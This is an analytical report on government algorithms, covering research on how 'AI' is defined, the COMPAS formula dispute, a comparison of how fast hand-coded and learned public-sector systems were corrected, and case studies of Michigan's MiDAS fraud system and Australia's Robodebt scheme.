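Research on government has a similar problem with the word "AI". Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 papers from leading journals in public administration and digital government. They took the eight most-cited papers a year from each field for 2019 to 2025, then dropped those that used AI only as a research tool.

A language model drafted a list of each paper's main claims. A human coder then read the whole paper, corrected the list and decided which of the five types of system each claim concerned. The coders also labelled claims as motivation, evidence or conclusion, so they could check whether the type of system stayed the same throughout a paper.

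| Problem | Papers, out of 91 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to tell which type of system the paper studied | 50 | 55% |
| Motivated by a different type of system from the one studied | 28 | 31% |
| Conclusions broader than the system studied can support | 37 | 41% |

Rystrøm and colleagues give a 2019 article by Wirtz and others as an example of all three problems. The article presented opacity and biased training data as challenges of AI in general, but its list of applications included rule-based systems, which have no training data.

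These percentages are approximate. A single mismatched claim was enough to put a paper in the second or third row. A second author rechecked the 148 flagged claims and rejected 20, but knew that a colleague had flagged them. The team did not measure how often two coders working separately would agree. The rule for the first row is also unclear. According to the main text, a paper belongs there if any of its descriptions of the system studied is too vague, but according to the appendix, it belongs there only if all of them are. Of the 91 papers, 33 were literature reviews or conceptual frameworks, which often have no particular system to describe.

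Nineteen papers clearly examined black-box models and 11 examined general-purpose ones, but only four examined glass-box models and two examined hand-coded systems. The most influential research therefore provides little evidence about benefits calculators like those in Arkansas and Spain. Rystrøm and colleagues found that authors often extended conclusions about black-box models to every other type.

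### Is inscrutability inherent or a choice?

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper treats one form of opacity as inherent in machine learning at scale. She takes understanding a model to mean following how it gets from inputs to output in terms a person can reason with. A learning program is not limited to such terms, since it keeps whatever combination of inputs fits the data. With thousands of inputs, even an expert with full access cannot follow the result, so more disclosure will not help.

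The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls this way of thinking a category error. People build software for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is good enough for that purpose before it is used. Outsiders can examine that decision by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they tested the result. Kroll calls this intensional understanding, as distinct from the extensional understanding that comes from measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects. He thinks the two together are enough to govern a system, and that designers could always have built it to allow both. In his view, if nobody can understand a system, its controllers have chosen to leave it that way, and he calls some such choices malpractice.

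Burrell's argument is weakest on the need for scale, because a public body chooses its model and a small model may be enough. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites several studies in which short, readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. One such model, which a judge could memorize, predicts an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences, is a man aged 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three priors. But results about age and criminal records do not carry over to photographs or free text. Burrell's argument is much stronger there because black-box models usually have a real advantage.

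Kroll's argument holds only if the designers had good reasons and recorded them. He concedes that reviewers generally cannot get design records, and that poorly documented development is "remarkably common". Arkansas lost the data it had used to set its care hours, and blaming someone for malpractice would not help reviewers learn the reasons for those hours.

Kroll also points out that aircraft are very complex but still come with strong safety guarantees. However, aircraft engineers can specify in advance what must always happen when a pilot moves a control, while nobody can specify in the same way which welfare claims are fraudulent. This is partly why cities try learned models.

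Kroll and Burrell disagree less than they seem to, because Kroll accepts that learned models are generally hard to understand "at a mechanistic level". They differ mainly over what people need to understand. As Kroll would expect, reporters did not need to trace the trees in Rotterdam's model to judge whether the city should have used it. But a woman who wanted to know exactly why the model had flagged her would still have faced the problem Burrell describes. Kroll opposes relying on a right to individual explanations, partly because they miss unfairness between groups. They do miss it, but a person appealing a decision has to argue about her own case.

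His claim that no system is "wholly inscrutable" is also modest, since one can measure the inputs and outputs of almost anything. It is a good reason to reject an agency's claim that nothing can be known about its model, but it does not show that anyone can explain a particular score.

### COMPAS, a secret formula

COMPAS has featured so heavily in debates about machine learning that Rudin and colleagues think people forget it is not a modern machine learning method. For example, a review in The New York Review of Books of a book about sentencing algorithms describes them as programs that adjust how they proceed based on the data they analyse.

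Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS and now trades as equivant, publishes a guide with this formula for the risk of a violent offence:

risk = −(w<sub>1</sub> × age) − (w<sub>2</sub> × age at first arrest) + (w<sub>3</sub> × history of violence) + (w<sub>4</sub> × vocation and education) + (w<sub>5</sub> × history of noncompliance)

The last three terms in the COMPAS formula are scores from a questionnaire. The guide leaves out the weights, so a defendant cannot check the calculation. COMPAS is still legible despite this secrecy, because anyone who had the weights and the questionnaire's scoring rules could do the calculation on paper.

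Rudin and colleagues tested the formula on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They looked for people who had no criminal record and had been arrested for the first time. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the formula is right, plotting their scores against age should give a straight line. Instead, the line was bent, and in the violence score, one year of age made about eight times as much difference for people under 22 as for people over 48.

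That bend affects a 2016 finding by the news organization ProPublica that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records. ProPublica had allowed for age by sorting people into three broad bands, which treats everyone within a band alike. If Black defendants tend to be younger, some of the effect of age will then look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the general reoffending score and tried to predict what was left. Adding race as a predictor reduced the typical error of their simplest model only from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

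They could not confirm this, because they did not have the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use. It also does not affect ProPublica's other main finding, summarized by Kroll, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. ProPublica got that result by comparing scores with later arrests, which required no assumptions about the formula. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would be just as unfair by that measure.

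Northpointe replied that the published formula was "clearly informal" and that a guide for practitioners was no place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues, who quote the reply, responded: "It is an equation!" They report that Northpointe also described COMPAS as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables, which would make it a glass-box model. The company seems to have conceded the main point, that age does not enter the formula in the way the guide shows.

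The company, equivant, was right about some things, including its complaint that critics confused secrecy with complexity. Secrecy had made a fairly simple formula look complicated, even to experts. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to a study that had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, explaining that most of the questions assess a defendant's needs and do not predict risk. Two years later, Rudin and colleagues repeated the figure as evidence that COMPAS is complicated, then acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137.

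### What officials can read

Northpointe also said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. If so, the formula is secret from defendants but not from the agencies that score them. Officials who rely on the score may still not understand it. Rudin and colleagues report that Broward County used a score designed for parole to decide whom to release before trial. Publishing the weights would not correct that mistake, because the officials needed to know what each score was for.

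Rudin and colleagues quote the law professor Brandon Garrett, who observes that judges understand COMPAS no better than the defence does. Suppose a judge is sentencing a 20-year-old who has just finished a drug treatment programme. She wants to allow for the programme, but she does not know how many points he got for his age, so she cannot tell how much difference the programme should make. She may also treat his youth as a sign of risk when the score has already counted it. She can then only ignore the score or defer to it.

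Garrett's observation is mainly about secrecy, because a judge who has never seen the formula has had no chance to try to understand it. Arkansas provides better evidence of inscrutability, since neither the nurses who worked with the formula nor the official who completed its paperwork understood how it worked. The successful appeals there were mostly decided on procedure, so they show little about whether hearing officers could have checked a calculation. All of this evidence comes from individual disputes, and nobody knows how many judges, appeal officers or caseworkers could understand such a system if they had access to it. An agency could find out cheaply by giving them a few worked cases.

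A judge who knew every weight in COMPAS could still easily misread its scores. The program converts each raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing the defendant with a local population. A 7 means that he falls in the seventh tenth of that population, not that he has a 70 percent chance of reoffending, and the same answers might give him a 6 in another county. Kroll argues that publishing code helps only if enough people examine it, and that the responsible authorities sometimes have the information they need and still fail to act. He also warns that people tend to trust a computer's answer, so a plausible explanation can make a wrong score more convincing.

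### The wrong remedy

The phrase "black box" does not distinguish secrecy from technical inscrutability, so people often try to solve the wrong problem. Several research teams have built statistical imitations of COMPAS to work out how it behaves. That is reasonable when nobody can interpret a model, but the developer of COMPAS already knew how it worked. Rudin and colleagues point out that these imitations can also mislead, because the researchers lack many of the inputs. For instance, if age is correlated with an answer about employment that the researchers don't have, the imitation will attribute some of the effect of employment to age.

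Ordering only disclosure is the opposite mistake, because the person who receives the system needs an expert to read or test it.

In 2016, a defendant named Loomis argued before Wisconsin's Supreme Court that the use of COMPAS in sentencing violated his right to due process. The court rejected his claim, stressing that the score was only advisory, but required reports containing a score to carry a written warning that the company had invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. Because the company could explain the score, the court could have allowed its use in sentencing only on condition that an expert for the defence be shown the weights. A warning may be the best a court can do when nobody can explain a score.

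## Were systems with readable rules corrected faster than learned models?

The record gives little evidence that systems with readable rules were corrected faster. In the 15 cases below, officials took a median of 32 months after the first complaint to correct a hand-coded system and 8 months to correct a learned one, but that difference depends on a few uncertain dates. The difference in correction time between systems that agencies had disclosed and those they kept secret is larger and more stable.

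Each case has up to five dates: when the agency began using the system, when somebody first objected on record, when officials admitted a fault, when they fixed or stopped the system, and when the people harmed got redress. Time to correction runs from the first recorded objection to when officials fixed or stopped the system. A dash means the event has not happened or has no clear date. A plus sign means "at least".

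| System | Type | In use from | First complaint | Admission | Stop or fix | Redress | Months to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Hand-coded, disclosed | Aug 2020 | Aug 2020 | Aug 2020 | Aug 2020 | Aug 2020 | 0 (four days) |
| US student-aid formula | Hand-coded, disclosed | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Jan 2024 | Mar 2024 | – | 3 |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Hand-coded, secret | Oct 2013 | Apr 2015 | Feb 2016 | Aug 2015 | 2017 to 2024 | 4 |
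| Arkansas, care hours | Hand-coded, secret | Jan 2016 | May 2016 | Oct 2016 | Jan 2019 | Partial | 32 |
| Australia, Robodebt | Hand-coded, secret | 2016 | Dec 2016 | Nov 2019 | Nov 2019 | From 2020 | 35 |
| Spain, BOSCO | Hand-coded, secret | By 2018 | 2018 | – | – | – | 95+ |
| UK Post Office, Horizon | Hand-coded, secret | 1999 to 2000 | 2000 | Dec 2019 | Dec 2019 | From 2019 | 228+ |
| Oregon, child-welfare screening | Learned, disclosed | 2018 | Apr 2022 | – | Jun 2022 | – | 2 |
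| Amsterdam, Smart Check | Learned, disclosed | Jun 2023 | 2023 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2023 | – | 5 at most |
| Illinois, Rapid Safety Feedback | Learned, disclosure unclear | 2015 | May 2017 | Dec 2017 | Dec 2017 | – | 7 |
| Rotterdam, welfare fraud | Learned, secret | 2017 | Apr 2021 | – | 2021 | – | 8 at most |
| Netherlands, childcare benefit | Learned, secret | 2013 | Aug 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | From 2020 | About 35 |
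| Idaho, care budgets | Learned, secret | By 2011 | 2012 | – | 2017 | 2017 | About 60 |
| Sweden, parental benefit | Learned, secret | By 2017 | 2018 | – | Still in use Nov 2024 | – | 71+ |
| Netherlands, SyRI | Undisclosed type | 2014 | 2018 | – | Feb 2020 | – | 23 |

Some classifications and dates required judgment. Idaho's formula counts as learned because the state fitted it to past records, although experts could read the result. Amsterdam's dates cover the live pilot, so no complaint about its results can predate June 2023. BOSCO has no confirmed repair date. Horizon's date of December 2019 marks the end of the official defence, when the High Court ruled on the software's faults, but the Post Office continued to use it after that.

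### Michigan's fraud system

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, shows how much the choice of dates matters. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned it on in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). It also cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced the software, as Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) reports.

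The agency wrote the rules for MiDAS as decision trees, and a contractor, Fast Enterprises, turned them into code. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had reported, and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed.

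Some of the disagreements came from the program's arithmetic. It could divide a person's wages for a quarter by 13 and treat the result as her pay for every week. Metro Times describes a computer specialist, "Sue", who started a job on February 14, 2014. If she earned $6,500 by the end of March, for example, the program would have recorded $500 a week from January 1, including six weeks when she had no job and could properly claim benefits. The agency demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and pay $9,000 in penalties. Her lawyer showed an administrative judge a spreadsheet of the error, her employer confirmed when she had started, and the judge dismissed the charge.

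Claimants had 10 days to answer the questionnaire online or 14 days on paper, and MiDAS treated a failure to reply as deliberate fraud. It also found fraud when a claimant ticked certain answers, even if she had written that any mistake was unintentional. The program had no step for distinguishing lies from mistakes. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lawsuit's named plaintiff, stopped claiming in 2013 and did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account the following year. The agency asked her to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

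A rule that equates silence with fraud is very easy to understand, and a lawyer could have objected to it after one reading. But Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the exact process was not public. The earliest dated complaint is a federal lawsuit from April 2015, 18 months after the launch, though there were probably earlier ones. Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that nobody followed his advice. In a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not establish when he gave the advice or to which director.

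Michigan stopped its automatic fraud decisions before admitting the fault. The unemployment agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched them off around August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September she was still telling the US Department of Labor that federal rules did not clearly forbid them. The agency did not say it generally agreed with a critical state audit until the following February, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

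The state kept collecting old debts after new decisions stopped. It took money from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016. She had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. The state suspended collection under a settlement that dealt with the remaining cases, announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). If that counts as the correction, correcting MiDAS took 22 months rather than 4.

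People often say that MiDAS was wrong 93 percent of the time, and Carr gives that as its error rate. The figure comes from the first 22,427 cases that the agency reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The full results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

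| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money she was not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, which its rules barely covered. The investigators' decisions were reversed less often than the computer's, though they may have handled different sorts of cases. Their reversal rate was still very high, perhaps partly because staff could use the same trees to decide cases.

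Redress took the longest. Nearly 40,000 people had received refunds totalling $20.8 million by early 2019, when the State of Michigan asked for help finding 500 more who were due refunds, in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement for the wider damage, shared by about 3,000 people, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Cahoo's separate suit ended in defeat in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), when the Sixth Circuit appeals court found that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that two agency supervisors violated clearly established law.

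### Two published formulas

England's 2020 exam-grade algorithm lasted four days. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, so teachers estimated a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, wrote a procedure to adjust the estimates because it did not want grades to rise sharply. For each subject at each school, the procedure took the spread of grades from recent years, corrected it for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank.

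Suppose nobody taking physics at a school had earned more than a B in the past three years, but Amira's teachers ranked her first and expected an A*. The procedure would give her a B unless her class had much better earlier results than previous classes. Her own work in physics affected her rank but not the highest grade available. In very small classes Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead, which tended to help private schools.

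Pupils received their A-level results on August 13. The procedure had lowered nearly 40 percent of the teachers' grades in England. Ofqual published a long technical report the same day, so critics could argue about the method. Pupils protested, and on August 17 the government let them have their teachers' grades. Counting from July, when a parliamentary committee raised concerns about fairness, the correction took about five weeks, which is still one of the shortest times in the table.

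Readable rules helped the critics of the exam grades, but the circumstances were also unusually favourable. Hundreds of thousands of families received disappointing grades on the same morning, and the teachers' grades were ready as a replacement, so officials could reverse almost every decision at once. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that owners who gave one up mostly did not reverse its past decisions, though it names the exam grades as an exception.

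The American student-aid formula is a cleaner test of what outsiders can find by reading, because the government publishes the whole calculation. The formula estimates how much a family can afford to pay for college, and it ignores a protected part of the family's income. The law required the Department of Education to raise the protected amounts with inflation, but the department used old figures when it launched a new version of the student-aid form in December 2023.

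Suppose, using invented numbers, that the protected amount should have risen by 18 percent, from $30,000 to $35,400. A family earning $40,000 would have $10,000 counted as available under the old figure but only $4,600 under the new one, so using the old figure makes the family look richer and cuts the student's aid. Anyone who knew the law could compare the two tables, and specialists did so within weeks. In January 2024 the department announced that it would update the figures, which it expected to add $1.8 billion in aid, but colleges had to wait until March for corrected records. Nobody needed a refund because the correction came before the aid was due to be paid.

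### Oregon and Illinois

The cases in which learned models ended quickly are harder to interpret. Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool helped hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse. In 2018 they had sent 51 percent of 85,974 reports for investigation. Within two years of a report, the state removed a child from home in 13 percent of the cases it investigated and in 8 percent of those it did not. The department thought a model might help staff choose better.

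Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) explained in a 2019 account of the method that the tool used more than 180 variables to predict, for each child, the chance that the state would remove the child within two years if it investigated, and the chance of a later investigation if it did not. Workers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 4 and could overrule it.

Other inputs, such as the number of past reports, could stand in for race even if the designers deleted it. They therefore set different cut-offs for different racial groups, so that the rates at which the model wrongly labeled children high-risk or wrongly labeled them low-risk would each be more similar across groups. They published this correction with a demonstration on public data.

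In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that a Pennsylvania tool similar to Oregon's had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reported that Oregon told its staff on May 19 that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June. Johnson and colleagues treat this as a case in which press coverage led an agency to drop a system. The department denied this. A spokesman told Willamette Week that Oregon had chosen to replace its screening process in 2021, and that the new process did not include the score (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*, 2022).

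Both accounts may be partly true. The email to staff mentioned equity, and the timing is suggestive, but agencies seldom redesign a hotline in three weeks. If the department's account is right, Oregon did not correct a fault and hardly belongs in the table. The date of the first complaint is also doubtful, because Senator Ron Wyden said he had long been concerned about the state's algorithms.

Illinois admitted that its child-welfare model did not work. The state's child-welfare agency had paid for Rapid Safety Feedback, which scored children from 1 to 100. The non-profit Eckerd Connects had developed the model in Florida from records of children who had died or suffered serious harm. Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software* reports that the model gave about 4,100 Illinois children a "90 percent" chance of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 a "100 percent"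 chance. The model did not flag two very young children who died after repeated allegations of abuse.

People could see that something was wrong without reading the model. If a score of 90 percent had meant a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. In December 2017 the director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). Eckerd Connects stood by the model and blamed errors in the state's data. Walker and Eckerd could both be right, since a model built on accurate records can still fail when it is given inaccurate ones. The scores may also have measured how closely a case resembled past ones, and been carelessly labelled as percentages.

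The evidence for the starting date is weak here as well. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a May 2017 newspaper story, but that story was more about the agency's contract with Eckerd than about the predictions. A journalist had already requested records on the software in December 2016, according to *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback* (Morisy, 2016), but that request does not count as a complaint.

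### Two Dutch systems

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check. It was trained on past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials who received a high-scoring file were not told why the model had picked it. Families who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

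The national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of several hundred families in August 2017. This is the complaint listed in the table, but it concerned a fraud team's harsh methods, and the public learned about the model only later. The authority stopped using the model in 2020, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. Families received 30,000 euros each, one of the few cases of financial redress that Johnson and colleagues found. The model was one of several causes of the harm. The repayment rule, which anyone could read, would have ruined families however officials chose them.

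SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from many Dutch agencies to flag possible benefit, tax and labour fraud in particular neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose its risk model, so nobody outside could tell whether people had written the rules or a computer had learned them from data. Civil-rights groups sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The judges did not need to know whether the rules were written or learned. Because that was not disclosed, this comparison can count SyRI only as a secret system, not as an example of either type.

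### The medians

The median is the middle value when the times are sorted, or halfway between the middle two when there is an even number of them. It suits this table because Horizon's 19 years would dominate an average, and because BOSCO's exact time does not affect the median as long as it is long.

| Group | Months, in order | Median | Without the longest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded (7) | 0, 3, 4, 32, 35, 95+, 228+ | 32 | (4 + 32) ÷ 2 = 18 |
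| Learned (7) | 2, 5, 7, 8, 35, 60, 71+ | 8 | (7 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7.5 |
| Disclosed (4) | 0, 2, 3, 5 | (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 2 |
| Secret or unclear (11) | 4, 7, 8, 23, 32, 35, 35, 60, 71+, 95+, 228+ | 35 | (32 + 35) ÷ 2 = 33.5 |

Classifying Idaho's system differently changes little. If it is counted as hand-coded because its formula was readable, the median is 33.5 months for hand-coded systems and 7.5 months for learned ones. If Amsterdam's readable model is moved too, the median is 32 months for systems that experts could read and 8 months for the rest.

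Two other doubts affect the comparison more. Without Oregon, the median correction time for learned models rises from 8 months to 21.5. If Spain's ministry quietly repaired BOSCO a year after the first complaint, the median for hand-coded systems falls from 32 months to 12. With both changes, the learned models become the slower group. Because two disputed cases can reverse the result, the comparison does not show that either type gets corrected faster.

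Measuring from when the agency began using the system also reverses the result. The hand-coded systems took 0, 3, 22, 36, 40, 95+ and 228+ months, a median of 36. The learned ones took 5, 24, 48, 48, 72, 83+ and 84 months, a median of 48, with some figures rounded to whole years. Learned models ran longer before anyone complained but ended sooner afterwards. The months before the complaint harmed the people affected as much as the months after it.

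Disclosed systems still have the shorter median correction time after these changes. If Illinois counts as disclosed, the medians are 3 months for disclosed systems and 35 for the rest. Robodebt's classification is also arguable, because outsiders soon worked out its method of averaging incomes. Counting it as disclosed gives medians of 3 and 33.5 months. The four disclosed systems have four of the five shortest times. Only five of the 1,365 ways to choose four systems from 15 would put all four among the quickest five, so if disclosure were unrelated to speed, a result like this would occur about once in 270 tries.

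That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but disclosure may not be the cause. Amsterdam's officials shared their model and also wanted to know whether it was fair, so they might have stopped it even if they hadn't shared it. The exam grading and student aid systems affected huge numbers of people at once, so officials would have faced complaints even if they had hidden the formulas. Still, Johnson and colleagues found that early public notice sometimes ended a system before it harmed anyone. They mention an algorithm that Missouri proposed for allocating home care, which legal-aid groups and researchers tested with nurses' assessments of 1,200 patients. The seven factors they link to an algorithm's end don't include whether people wrote its rules or a computer learned them.

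### Cases the table misses

Every system in the table became well known, usually because something had gone badly wrong. The table therefore omits any fault that an agency fixed quickly, before reporters noticed, and any model that is still wrongly flagging people who don't know it exists. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that governments had cancelled or paused, 18 of them banned before any known use. They warn that it is hard to learn where such systems operate, let alone where officials have dropped them.

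BOSCO and Sweden's model were still running when the record ended, so the table gives a minimum time for each. Leaving them out would have made correction look faster than it was for both types of system.

The two types also do different jobs. Most of the hand-coded systems set a payment, a grade or a debt, and the person affected soon noticed the change. Most of the learned ones chose whom to investigate. A mother whose care allowance falls by a third will notice that week, but a mother who is inspected because of a score may assume the visit is routine. This delays the first complaint about a learned model and so shortens its measured time to correction.

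The same difference makes learned models easier to switch off. Oregon's hotline workers could keep answering calls after the state dropped its score, but new enrollees in Arkansas had to wait for care when the state had to stop using its formula. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products were much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other procedures depended. None of the learned models in the table was repaired and kept in service. Amsterdam tried to repair its model, but the new version was biased in the opposite direction. When a learned model was corrected quickly, it was usually because officials had abandoned it, whereas the student-aid formula returned to use with the right numbers.

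Learned models are newer, too. Postmasters began complaining about Horizon in 2000, when few reporters or judges had experience questioning a computer's output. Most of the learned models drew their first complaints in 2017 or later, after several algorithm scandals had made the news. A fair test would compare hand-coded and learned systems that did the same job in the same years with the same degree of disclosure, but the table contains no such pair.

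## What kept known errors running, and what ended them?

Officials in Australia and Britain kept using two hand-coded systems for years after people inside the responsible organizations learned of serious faults. The Australian system's rules could be explained in one sentence. In both countries, people who knew about the faults kept the evidence from those who could have acted on it, and it took a lawsuit to end this.

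### Robodebt's averaging rule

Robodebt is the nickname of a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only her employer's total for a longer period, often a whole year. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, the department compared that total with the earnings she had reported and asked her to explain any discrepancy online. If she did not, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her earnings for each.

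Suppose Lena earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no earnings for those fortnights. Her employer told the tax office that it had paid her A$26,000 that year. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus half of any earnings above A$140.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
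|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefits | 0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 | 500 − (1,000 − 140) ÷ 2 = 70 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | 500 | 500 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | 0 | 13 × 430 = 5,590 |

The department also added a 10 percent penalty, so it would have demanded A$6,149 from Lena, who owed nothing.

Officials had occasionally used averaging before, usually with the recipient's agreement. It works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but badly for people with irregular jobs. According to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, students are especially likely to be misjudged because the Australian tax and academic years don't coincide.

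Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details when necessary. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department also left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so people would have to reply online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

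### What officials knew before the launch

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, asked its own lawyers about averaging before the scheme began. They replied in November 2014 that the plan did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

That year, Human Services did its own comparison of debts calculated by averaging with debts worked out by hand. Just over 95 percent of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure presumably includes small differences as well as large ones. Even so, the result was terrible, and Human Services had obtained it through the kind of outcome audit that critics elsewhere spent years trying to arrange.

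In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Less than two weeks after the social services minister signed the briefing, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no new legislation was required. The proposal did not mention averaging, and the version that went to Cabinet's spending committee in March said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The inquiry concluded that pressure to find savings had discouraged officials from raising or hearing objections.

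Some questions of individual responsibility were not settled until 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that a senior Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by four of the six people investigated, including the minister, Scott Morrison.

### Hundreds of lost appeals

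By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported many cases of people receiving plainly wrong debts. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister and explained why averaging gave wrong figures. From then on, the government could not say that the fault had gone unnoticed because the method was too obscure.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first gave him a new legal opinion saying that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", and withheld the 2014 opinion. When his office asked for earlier advice, the department sent the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's April report found that the scheme's rules accurately reflected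 the law, and ministers cited it for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

Meanwhile, recipients were winning appeals. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the inquiry's count of decisions by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviews government decisions. In 431 cases, the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had calculated it by averaging. It accepted averaging in another 114. Averaging therefore failed in 79 percent of these appeals, though people with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful, and did so four more times that year.

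Human Services followed each ruling only in the case it concerned and kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal. Under its own arrangements with Social Services, it should have referred such rulings to that department so the two could decide whether to challenge them.

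In Arkansas, most successful appeals were decided on procedural grounds and never tested the formula. Australia's tribunal often examined the method, but the method stayed in use because the department treated each defeat as a problem with one person's file. The right to appeal therefore did little to correct the rule, even when the people hearing the appeals understood it.

Two departments failed to follow up further warnings. In 2017 the consultancy PwC prepared a critical report on the scheme, but Human Services never took delivery of it. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm's bill but never asked for a final version.

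### The lawsuits that ended averaging

In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the Federal Court to review her debt. The department recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But government lawyers, having now examined the question properly, advised in March that averaging could not establish her debt and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers.

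The department took five months to prepare the request. By then a second recipient, Deanna Amato, had sued. On September 24 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The minister learned of the advice on October 29, and on November 19 he announced that the government would stop basing debts on averaging alone. It then settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that her averaged income was not enough to prove a debt.

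The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the scheme cost roughly A$971 million and saved A$406 million, so it lost about A$565 million, although it was meant to save money.

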